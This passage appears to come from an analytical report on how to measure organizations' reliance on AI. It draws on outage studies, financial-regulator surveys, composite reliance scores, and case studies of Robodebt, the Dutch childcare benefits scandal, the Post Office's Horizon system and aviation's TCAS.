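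That figure comes from a single measure in one group. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing a new version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. The other three measures for this group, including total activity, did not change significantly, and neither did any of the four measures for users who listed no organization. If eight independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third.

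A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. The study covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used different measures of output. It compared the four working days after the ban with four working days the week before.

Overall output did not change significantly. The one clear exception was that Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue (a record of a bug or other task). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these users had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, though they also say ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. They defined "less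 experienced" as having a GitHub account created in 2017 or later, so the group may include some experienced programmers who joined GitHub late.

Italy's ChatGPT ban was a poor test of fallback capacity. ChatGPT was only four months old, and developers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard. Italians also searched much more for software to get around the block. The lack of change in overall output could mean that developers hardly relied on ChatGPT, quickly replaced it, or worked just as well without it. These explanations have very different implications for an organization deciding how many manual staff to keep.

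Investors seem to have expected more damage. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed shares in less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. Lost work can hardly explain a gap that large. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would reduce their value by less than 1%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation of AI in general.

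#### Trading during outages

Stock markets provide evidence from shorter interruptions. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). This is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

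WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, individual investors' trades began to match the sentiment that AI tools would assign to company news, and that the match weakened during outages. This suggests that the AI influenced whether they bought or sold, which a count of trades alone wouldn't show.

Both findings are good evidence of reliance but don't show harm. An investor who waits three hours for ChatGPT to come back online may lose nothing, and might even avoid a bad trade.

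#### Work that stops and work that continues

Wu's study of automated traders on Ethereum shows why it matters where an organization uses AI. Ethereum is a public blockchain that records both the release of new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%).

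| Day | Accounts releasing a new program, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 |
| One day later | 0.82 |
| Two days later | 0.66 |
| Three days later | 1.23 |

Wu interprets the rise on the last day as delayed work being finished, although the rise could be due to chance. Over all four days, the total was about 15% below normal, with a confidence interval from almost no loss to about 31%. Measuring only the day of the outage would have suggested a loss twice as large.

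Programs that were already running mostly carried on. The most common type of trade stayed at 99% of its normal rate across all suppliers' outages. One exception was the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, which fell to between about a quarter and a half of its usual rate in most comparisons. Wu does not explain this drop, because such sales also depend on price movements.

The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI, so Wu has to infer it from the fall in new programs. The traders' non-trading programs serve as a check, and releases of those did not fall significantly. If the inference is right, the traders rely on AI to write programs but not to run them, so a short outage delays their next product without interrupting their current one. Larch has no such separation because its AI processes each case as it arrives.

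Using AI may erode people's skills, but it may also improve how well they work without AI, at least when the system shows them good answers they can reuse. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. The agents kept their faster pace during outages, apparently because they had learned from the assistant's suggestions.

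### When a supplier disappears

A forced withdrawal can last much longer than an outage. On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the company's limits on military use, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The president told agencies to stop "immediately", but CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology* reported that some, including the Defense Department, would get six months.

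On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). That set a deadline of September 2. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 11, officials still expected to need until October to move all classified AI work to other suppliers. The Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. They included Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir that used Claude to sort and analyze information. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October.

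The delay suggests substantial dependence, but legal uncertainty may also have contributed. In August, a district judge found the government's actions unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). Four weeks later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Until then, managers had some reason to wait before rebuilding their systems.

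Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs one of the affected systems, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. Even if Sankar is right, the episode is better evidence of substitutability than of fallback capacity, because the Pentagon had seven months to bring in other companies' models and its analysts didn't have to do the work by hand.

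Other customers had much less warning in June 2026. On June 13, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the US government had imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's top models at the time, and that the company said it would disable both for everyone. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the government was preparing to lift the controls on July 1.

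That interruption lasted about 12 working days. If Larch had lost its AI for that long and had no replacement, its backlog would have reached 8,400 cases, four times its limit, and taken 42 working days to clear. Most customers could presumably have switched to a different model, which would have helped them far more than a few extra caseworkers would have. An organization whose software worked with only one model would have had to rely on its staff.

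### Deaths in hospitals that lost their computers

The clearest evidence that losing a system can harm people comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked attacks on US hospitals to the records of patients in Medicare, a public insurance program mainly for people 65 and over. The hospitals treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week of an attack.

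The researchers looked at deaths among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, because hospitals under attack often send ambulances elsewhere and later arrivals might have differed from the usual patients. About 3 in 100 hospitalized Medicare patients normally die in the hospital, but about 4 in 100 did during an attack. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

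Fallback capacity has to include the quality of work as well as the amount. The hospitals kept treating about four-fifths of their usual number of patients, which would look strong by case count alone, but deaths rose.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to most medical AI in use today. A ransomware attack can take away patient records, test results and scheduling all at once, sometimes for weeks. If Fir's fracture system fails, the radiologists can still read the X-rays as they did before. The comparison would be closer for a hospital where AI writes the records, orders the tests and decides which patients doctors see first. Such a hospital could do worse than those in the study if its staff had never worked without AI.

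The study also doesn't show that the hospitals that relied most on their computers had the most deaths. To test this, researchers would have to measure each hospital's fallback capacity before an attack and then compare how patients fared across hospitals.

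## Sector surveys and composite scores

Comparing hospitals in this way would require every hospital to measure its reliance by the same rules. Financial regulators already collect data on AI from many firms, and their experience shows that such rules are hard to agree on.

### What financial regulators collect

*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization about how they track AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, collected the responses. A large majority of respondents collect data on adoption, most often by surveying firms. Fewer than half collect it every year, and none more often. Only a few ask firms how critical their AI applications are.

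One obstacle is that the authorities don't share a definition of AI. Some use the definition from the OECD or the EU AI Act, others have written their own, and a few have none. A credit model that counts as AI in one country could count as ordinary statistics in another. Firms also classify their systems differently. Some banks report a model they bought and modified as a third-party model, while others report it as their own, so two banks with identical systems could report third-party shares of 100% and 0%.

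Criticality is even harder to establish, because it depends on how the AI interacts with the rest of a firm's operations and on which suppliers, models and data the whole sector shares. The FSB warns that surveys alone may not be enough. If a survey had asked Larch's managers whether the benefits office could cope without its AI, they might have said yes, because their written plan still listed 30 caseworkers.

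The effort of answering is another obstacle, and it pushes surveys toward easier questions. One authority that got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey credited the survey's simplicity. A firm can say in a few seconds whether it uses AI, but finding out how much work would stop without it could take weeks.

The FSB suggests two kinds of indicator for adoption. Direct indicators include inventories of AI uses, broken down by activity, type of AI and importance, and the share of institutions that use AI for each purpose. Proxy indicators include AI patents, job postings and spending on technology. The proxies are easy to collect, but they could misrank firms by reliance. The largest US banks, for example, filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. Ranking banks by patents could place a bank that develops and patents its own AI, and may have the specialists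 to repair a broken system, above one that buys everything from a supplier and may be helpless when the supplier fails.

Other indicators come closer to dependence:

| Property | Indicators the FSB suggests | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | A register of critical AI services; the number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use third-party AI | Firms may disagree about what is critical |
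| Concentration | The number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers | Links that the firms don't know about |
| Substitutability | The relative cost and performance of widely used AI services | How long a particular firm would need to switch |

The last row shows that a public indicator can be a poor measure of the property it represents. A lender that has spent two years building its software around one model may need months to switch to another, even if a leaderboard shows that the two perform equally well at the same price.

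### The UK survey

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey on October 26, 2026, as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It had 196 respondents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and 105 of them completed the full version with detailed questions about AI agents. Financial News' *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) compares several results with those from 2024:

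| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that firms rated high in materiality | 16% | 7% |
| AI systems supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality systems supplied by third parties | 35% | 53% |

Materiality is the survey's closest measure of how much depends on a system. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), defined it as a rating of the impact of an AI use. Firms rated their own systems and could consider the sums or number of customers involved, the model's importance to business decisions, and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. The definition doesn't cover whether anyone could do the work without the AI.

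The share of high-materiality systems fell from 16% to 7%, but their number rose, so the total number of systems must have more than doubled. Firms seem to have added many minor tools, which lowered the share without necessarily reducing their reliance on AI. The number of respondents also grew by two-thirds, so the average number of high-materiality systems per firm could have risen or fallen.

The third-party figures are more worrying. In 2024, firms were about as likely to give a high rating to a third-party system as to one they had built themselves. Judging by the 2026 percentages, they gave high ratings to nearly 10% of third-party systems and only about 5% of their own. According to Financial News, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77% for AI developed in-house.

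#### Shares of uses and shares of firms

In 2024, respondents said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figures for agents are percentages of firms rather than of AI uses, so they are not directly comparable. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had agents that supported decisions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for some actions, and 2% had broadly autonomous agents.

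That 2% is about two firms, each of which could have one autonomous agent or a thousand. DIGIT concludes that most deployments support human decisions instead of replacing them, which may be true but doesn't follow from shares of firms. A question about particular activities was more informative. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting their plans for the coming year.

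The survey's percentages also don't describe a typical firm. Ten firms reported 43% of the AI systems, while almost half of firms reported ten systems or fewer, so any percentage of systems depends heavily on a few large institutions. Participation was voluntary, as Berchem (2026) notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, so firms with an interest in AI may have been more likely to respond. The regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between editions.

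*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), found that about 21% of financial firms had moved beyond the pilot stage with agents, according to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*. In the UK survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents. UK firms may be ahead, and the UK survey took place a few months later, when agents had probably spread further. But a firm where one team uses a coding agent could truthfully report that it has deployed agents without considering itself past the pilot stage.

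### Attempts at a score

A composite score is meant to reduce all this to one number per organization. Corinium's *The AI Criticality Index* introduces an interview with Grant Case about an index of how much a business depends on AI. Corinium, which runs conferences for data executives, argues that adoption figures and token counts don't capture that dependence, and that the index can help a firm see what it would lose if a major AI provider became unavailable. The aim is sensible, but Corinium's summary doesn't list the index's inputs or weights, and it mentions no test of whether firms with high scores suffer more when their AI fails. Without the inputs and weights, two auditors couldn't check whether they would give the same firm the same score.

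*Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about what goes into its score, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and is meant to track how deeply AI is embedded in work. The score combines token use, adjusted for novelty and age, with how often and how recently people used the AI, how complex and autonomous the tasks were, and how much organizational leverage the use had. None of these inputs measures whether anyone checks the output or could do the work without the AI. Alder, whose adjusters check everything, could score as high as Birch on most of them. So far, Rajah and colleagues have illustrated the score only with synthetic scenarios.

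#### Amplification and delegation

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, distinguish AI use that improves results without weakening people's own abilities from use that gradually hands the reasoning over to the AI. Their inputs are three performance figures for the same task: the person alone (*H*), the AI alone (*A*) and the two together (*T*). From these they calculate four metrics:

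- Cognitive Amplification Index = (*T* − the larger of *H* and *A*) ÷ the larger of *H* and *A*
- Dependency Ratio = *A* ÷ *T*
- Human Reliance Index = 1 − Dependency Ratio
- Human Cognitive Drift Rate = change in *H* ÷ time between tests

They don't weight the metrics or combine them into a score, because they think that no single one is sufficient.

The first metric, the amplification index, correctly shows that only one of Fir's two radiologists was more accurate with the AI than the AI was alone. Each radiologist got 90% of X-rays right alone, and the AI got 95%. Ruiz got 97.6% right with the AI, so her index is 0.027. Lund got 94% right with it, so hers is −0.011.

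The Dependency Ratio is less convincing. Ruiz's ratio is 0.97, which falls in the range that Di Santi and Florida label "AI-dominated", although she reads every X-ray herself before she sees the AI's answer. A good model makes this label almost unavoidable. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, an AI that is right 95% of the time produces a ratio of at least 0.95, however people use it. When performance means accuracy, then, the ratio mostly measures model capability.

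The four metrics are also partly redundant. The Human Reliance Index is 1 minus the Dependency Ratio. If the AI outperforms the person, the amplification index is 1 divided by the Dependency Ratio, minus 1, so only the drift rate adds information beyond that ratio.

Di Santi and Florida tested the metrics in a computer simulation whose rules made workers lose skill through AI use. Workers who always used the AI ended up with almost no skill, yet their average drift rate was −0.0004, practically zero and well within the variation between runs. This is probably because the reported figures came from the end of the simulation, when these workers had little skill left to lose. Similarly, an auditor who started testing Hazel's accountants after they had forgotten how to do the calculations would measure a drift rate of zero. An auditor therefore also needs to know how much skill people have now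 and how much the work requires.

Di Santi and Florida say that the metrics still need to be calibrated with human studies, and they call their cutoffs heuristic. They have not validated the framework against any real outcome, such as errors during an outage.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Even accurate measurements of each part of reliance wouldn't be enough to tell which of two firms relies more on AI. At Maple, a hypothetical lender, AI makes most lending decisions, but the firm has kept an older rule-based program that could handle 80% of the work. At Rowan, another hypothetical lender, people make most decisions, but they depend on AI to read and sort the documents, and the firm has scrapped its old filing system.

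| Measure | Maple | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that AI makes alone | 90% | 40% |
| Planted errors that reviewers miss | 30% | 50% |
| Staff below the required standard without AI | 20% | 40% |
| Work that stops without AI | 20% | 80% |
| **Score with weights of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%** | **58** | **47** |
| **Score with weights of 10%, 10%, 30% and 50%** | **28** | **61** |

The first set of weights suits a consumer regulator worried about unfair refusals, which can happen every day, while the second suits a regulator worried about a long outage. Both are defensible, but they rank the lenders in opposite orders. Equal weights would give Maple 40 and Rowan 52.5, but treating the four parts as equally important is also a judgment.

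An analyst could replace some of this judgment with evidence. If she knew how often each lender's AI was wrong or unavailable, and how much harm each failure caused, she could calculate the expected harm and derive the weights from it. But she would then have estimated the risk directly and would have little need for a proxy.

### What an average hides

Averages can also hide a single firm's dependence on one critical system. Suppose a bank has 20 AI systems and scores each from 0 to 100 according to how badly the bank would cope without it. Nineteen are minor tools that score 5. The other approves all outgoing payments, has no fallback and scores 100. The average is about 10. A second bank has 20 systems that all score 15, so it looks more dependent, although no single failure would do it much damage.

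The first bank could lower its average to about 7 by buying another 20 minor tools, but this would not make anything safer. The UK's high-materiality share may have dropped in much the same way.

One remedy is to give extra weight to the weakest point. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which grades companies' controls over AI agents in four layers, puts 60% of the weight on the lowest grade and 40% on the average. If each system at the two banks is graded from 0 (no way to cope) to 1 (no difficulty), this formula gives 0.36 to the bank with the payments system and 0.85 to the other, while a plain average gives 0.90 and 0.85.

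A stricter remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the grades together and takes a root, so one zero makes the whole score zero. *The CASE Framework* uses it only as a check, because if every company lacks the same layer, they all score zero and the index doesn't distinguish them. Both remedies also require leaving out unimportant systems. Otherwise, a bank with no replacement for the AI that writes its cafeteria menus could get the same score as one that can't make payments.

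### When firms that look safe share a supplier

Measuring each firm separately also leaves out what firms have in common. Suppose 20 lenders each have a 1% chance of losing their AI on any given day. If they use 20 unrelated suppliers, borrowers can almost always find a lender that is open. If they all use the same supplier, none of them can process applications on one day in 100. Each lender's own risk is 1% in both cases, so even perfectly accurate scores for each firm wouldn't reveal the difference.

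Fallbacks can overlap too. All 20 lenders might name the same backup supplier and each test the switch successfully at a different time. If the first supplier then failed, they would all switch within the same hour, and the backup might not have enough capacity. Shelby points out that an individual firm can't see a shared dependency like this or remove it through its own controls.

Institutions that share a model can also make the same mistakes. If one lender's AI wrongly rejects an applicant, the other 19 could reject them too. The FSB suggests counting how many institutions use each popular model, because similar models could lead firms to trade in the same direction. It adds that there is still little empirical evidence that AI has affected markets in this way.

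In the UK, the three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. For AI models, the top three accounted for 44% of the suppliers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. These figures are only a rough guide to concentration, since the 2024 survey asked each firm to list its top three suppliers and counted a supplier of a bank's main credit model the same as a supplier of its staff chatbot.

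Suppliers can also share suppliers. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) bases an index on the idea that makers of AI models need chips, energy, skilled staff, capital and data, and can't replace one with more of another. A lender that divides its work between two model makers is protected against a software fault at one of them, but perhaps not against a failure at a data center where both rent computers.

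The UK has begun to supervise some shared suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. Regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026, according to Financial News. All four provide cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, so a bank's most important AI supplier could still be outside the scheme.

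### A profile instead of a number

A profile that reports each part of reliance separately is better than a single score for comparing organizations. It would show that Maple makes more decisions by AI and that Rowan would cope worse in an outage. Each regulator could look at the part that matters for its work.

A profile can still support a ranking in some cases. If a third lender had higher figures than Maple in all four rows, any set of positive weights would rank it as more reliant. When two firms are each higher on some rows, as Maple and Rowan are, their order depends on the weights, and a single score hides this dependence.

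The main argument for a score is that a regulator responsible for thousands of firms can't study every profile and has to decide where to look first. It could do this without an average, by setting a limit for each part and examining any firm that exceeds one for a critical service. The limits would be judgments too, and some firms would try to stay just below them. But a firm couldn't offset a payments system with no fallback by adding harmless tools elsewhere.

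The profile should cover each critical service separately and name its AI supplier and backup supplier. A regulator that collects these names from every firm can count how many firms would stop working, or switch to the same backup, on the same day if a supplier failed.

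## Harm from simple systems that organizations relied on heavily

The strongest evidence for judging risk by reliance comes from three public scandals in which an institution acted on the output of crude software. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, the Dutch tax authority scored childcare-benefit claims for risk, and the UK Post Office's Horizon system kept branch accounts. A capability test would have ranked all of this software far below any current AI model.

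### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the employers' figures often covered a whole year. The software divided the yearly figure evenly among the fortnights and treated any excess over the declared income as a sign of underreporting, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

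Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and spent the second half on benefits. She correctly declared no income for those 13 fortnights, so she owed nothing. The software would average her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the year, which gives A$500 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, she would appear to have been overpaid by A$200 in each fortnight on benefits, or A$2,600 in total. A 10% penalty would bring the bill to A$2,860.

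The department had compared the same kinds of records since 2004 without relying on them in this way. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman, explains that the older process found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious and could ask employers for details. The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17 and stopped asking employers for details. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, which found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts or notifying people of them during the online phase.

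People could contest a debt, but they had to supply their own fortnightly income figures from as much as five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some people confirmed the yearly income figure because it was correct, without knowing that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

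The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019. By then, according to *Accountability and justice*, it had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of 2026. Some of those affected went without food, and some died by suicide.

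### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used software to score childcare benefit claims for the risk that they were wrong, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. For some years the inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials didn't see the reasons for a score, so they couldn't easily tell whether it made sense.

Officials, not the software, decided that a parent owed money, and they did so under an extremely harsh rule. A parent who received €10,000 in benefits for a year could have to repay all of it if she couldn't prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the childcare bill. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The authority also investigated whole childcare agencies for fraud and stopped payments to their customers, so many parents' troubles didn't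 begin with a risk score.

According to the trade publication Nextens, the parliamentary committee report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) concluded that parents hadn't stood a chance for years, and that the tax authority, the cabinet, parliament and the courts had all failed. Parents often couldn't find out what they had to disprove. In a debate recorded in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, one speaker complained that the authority had kept parents waiting nine months and then said it couldn't send them their files.

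By the end of 2025, the government had paid over €1.7 billion in compensation through its main scheme, an average of about €40,400 per parent, according to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). That is about 42,000 parents. About 60% of them received exactly €30,000, the minimum for anyone the government recognized as a victim, so the total does not measure how much parents lost. It also excludes about €1 billion in debts to public bodies that the government canceled, a figure members of parliament cite in Officiële bekendmakingen.

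### Horizon

Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied, recorded each post office's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The subpostmaster, who ran the branch, then counted what was there. If a bug recorded a £500 deposit twice, Horizon's cash figure would include £500 that had never been in the till.

The Post Office treated such shortfalls as real. It demanded that subpostmasters make up the money and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Why Media's *Post Office pays £1.3bn in Horizon redress* puts the number at over 900 between 1999 and 2015. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, attributes the suffering to "misplaced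 reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon".

A subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall needed evidence of a bug, which usually only the Post Office or Fujitsu had. For most of this period, courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The inquiry found that a number of senior people knew the original version of Horizon could make errors (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

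The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that the inquiry found at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, 10 of whom attempted it, and that more than 13 may have killed themselves. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million by that date. Many of the claimants were never prosecuted but had lost money or their businesses.

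### Whether a measurement would have raised an alarm

An evaluator who had examined the three institutions at the time might have scored them roughly like this:

| Part of reliance | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision share | High: software set most of the debts | Low: software picked claims to review, and officials decided | Low on paper: people chose whom to prosecute, using its figures |
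| Checking by people | Very poor: debts went out without review | Poor: officials questioned parents' claims more than the scores | Poor: investigators looked for missing money, not bugs |
| Remaining skill | Good: officers could still calculate a debt | Probably good: officials still assessed claims | Mixed: branches could count cash, but few people could trace a bug |
| Fallback capacity | Low: about 3% of the planned reviews by hand | Probably good: officials could select claims in other ways | Poor: branches kept their accounts in Horizon |

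Decision share would have flagged only Robodebt, and perhaps not even that. Glenn reports that the online system accounted for 126,571 of the 1,569,911 people who received debt notices from the department in 2016. The department-wide share would therefore have been 8%, which managers could have called modest. It was that low partly because the full rollout had begun only in September.

According to a whistleblower's account in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officers weren't allowed to check the software's results against evidence that people had already provided. Tests of the officers' skill would still have been reassuring, because those who recalculated a disputed debt could get it right.

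Fallback capacity is also a poor guide here because stopping Robodebt would have left the people the government was pursuing better off, though the government would have collected less. By contrast, when the AI stops at Larch, the benefits office, people go without money they need. The department paused Robodebt in January 2017, then resumed it.

Checking was the only thing that was poor in all three cases. A planted-error test would probably have revealed this. For example, testers could have added a false shortfall to one branch's accounts and seen whether investigators traced it to the software. Robodebt also needed a much simpler test. Officials could have picked 100 debts at random, obtained the payslips, and estimated the share of debts that were wrong to within about 10 percentage points.

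Glenn suggested something similar in April 2017, after learning that the department had never modeled how many debts were too high. The ombudsman's report lists five complainants whose combined debts fell from A$16,211 to A$1,210 after reassessment. People who complain are more likely than others to have a wrong debt, so these cases don't give an estimate for the whole scheme, but they were a good reason to check how many other debts were too high.

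About 20% of the people the department contacted about a discrepancy turned out to have no debt, roughly the same share as under the manual process. Glenn took this as a sign that the new system was no worse, but the 20% included only people who had replied with an explanation. Anyone who never saw the letter was given a debt calculated by averaging, and the department counted it as a debt found. The manual process had also concentrated on the most suspicious cases. The new system covered milder cases too and should have cleared a larger share of people, so the unchanged share was, if anything, a sign that it was worse.

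#### Warnings that officials ignored

The results of a 2015 pilot should have stopped Robodebt's managers. The pilot implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging, according to the Royal Commission's report, as excerpted by Self Employed Australia. Members of an appeals tribunal later ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. In the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, a Senate committee urged the department to resume manual checking and use actual fortnightly earnings.

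Outside scrutiny failed partly because officials gave false information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled another department while the scheme was being prepared for cabinet, and that another had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. Glenn's report concluded that the debts were accurate given the information available to the department. Ministers cited it to defend the scheme, and averaging continued for another two and a half years. Some of the same officials might have supplied the figures for a reliance score if a regulator had asked for one.

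### How much of the harm came from the software

Better software would not have made these institutions safe. In-house lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with Australia's social security law. A modern AI model might have estimated people's fortnightly earnings more accurately, but an estimate wouldn't have been the evidence of actual income that the law required. The flaw also didn't depend on automation, since staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies before the online system was ready.

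The institutions also had incentives to rely on these systems, because they gained when the output went against someone. Robodebt was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Dutch officials were under strong political pressure to fight fraud, and the Post Office had money and its reputation at stake in Horizon's accuracy. In all three cases, the person affected had to prove the output wrong.

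Robodebt is also an imperfect comparison for modern AI because anyone told how it calculated debts could work out whom it would treat unfairly. Lawyers did so before the scheme began. A language model's mistakes don't follow such a simple rule, and an institution that ignored an obvious flaw for four years could take even longer to acknowledge one that appears only in unusual cases.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

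Heavy reliance on automation can also save lives. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that picks up signals from nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will come closest. If a collision looks possible within about half a minute, the system tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots must respond within seconds, even if air traffic control has told them to do the opposite. TCAS would look as alarming as Robodebt if judged by the share of decisions it makes and how little people check them.

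The best-known accident involving the collision-avoidance system TCAS happened because a crew relied on it too little. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS alerts directed the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. A controller, unaware of this, told the passenger crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard. International rules now state clearly that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller, and engineers later improved how the software responds when one crew moves against its instructions.

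That response shows an important difference between aviation and the three scandals. A pilot doesn't have time to check the instruction, but other people examine the system before and after the flight. Aviation investigators don't work for the airline, and they can reconstruct an accident or a near miss from flight recorders and radar. When they find a fault, regulators can change the rules or the software for every airline, whereas Robodebt's tribunal rulings changed individual debts and left the system as it was.

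TCAS also differs from Horizon in who its errors harm. A false alarm from TCAS usually causes only a brief climb or descent, but a collision it failed to warn of would kill the pilots as well as the passengers, so everyone who could fix the system wants to hear about its errors. A false shortfall reported by Horizon could send a subpostmaster to prison, while the Post Office collected money it had not lost.

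In some ways, the comparison is too favorable to TCAS. Controllers normally keep aircraft apart, so TCAS is a backup, whereas the Post Office used Horizon for all its branch accounts. TCAS also has an easier task, since the positions of two aircraft are much simpler to establish than a person's honesty. And it can't tell pilots to climb or descend when they are too close to the ground, as when an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington in January 2025.

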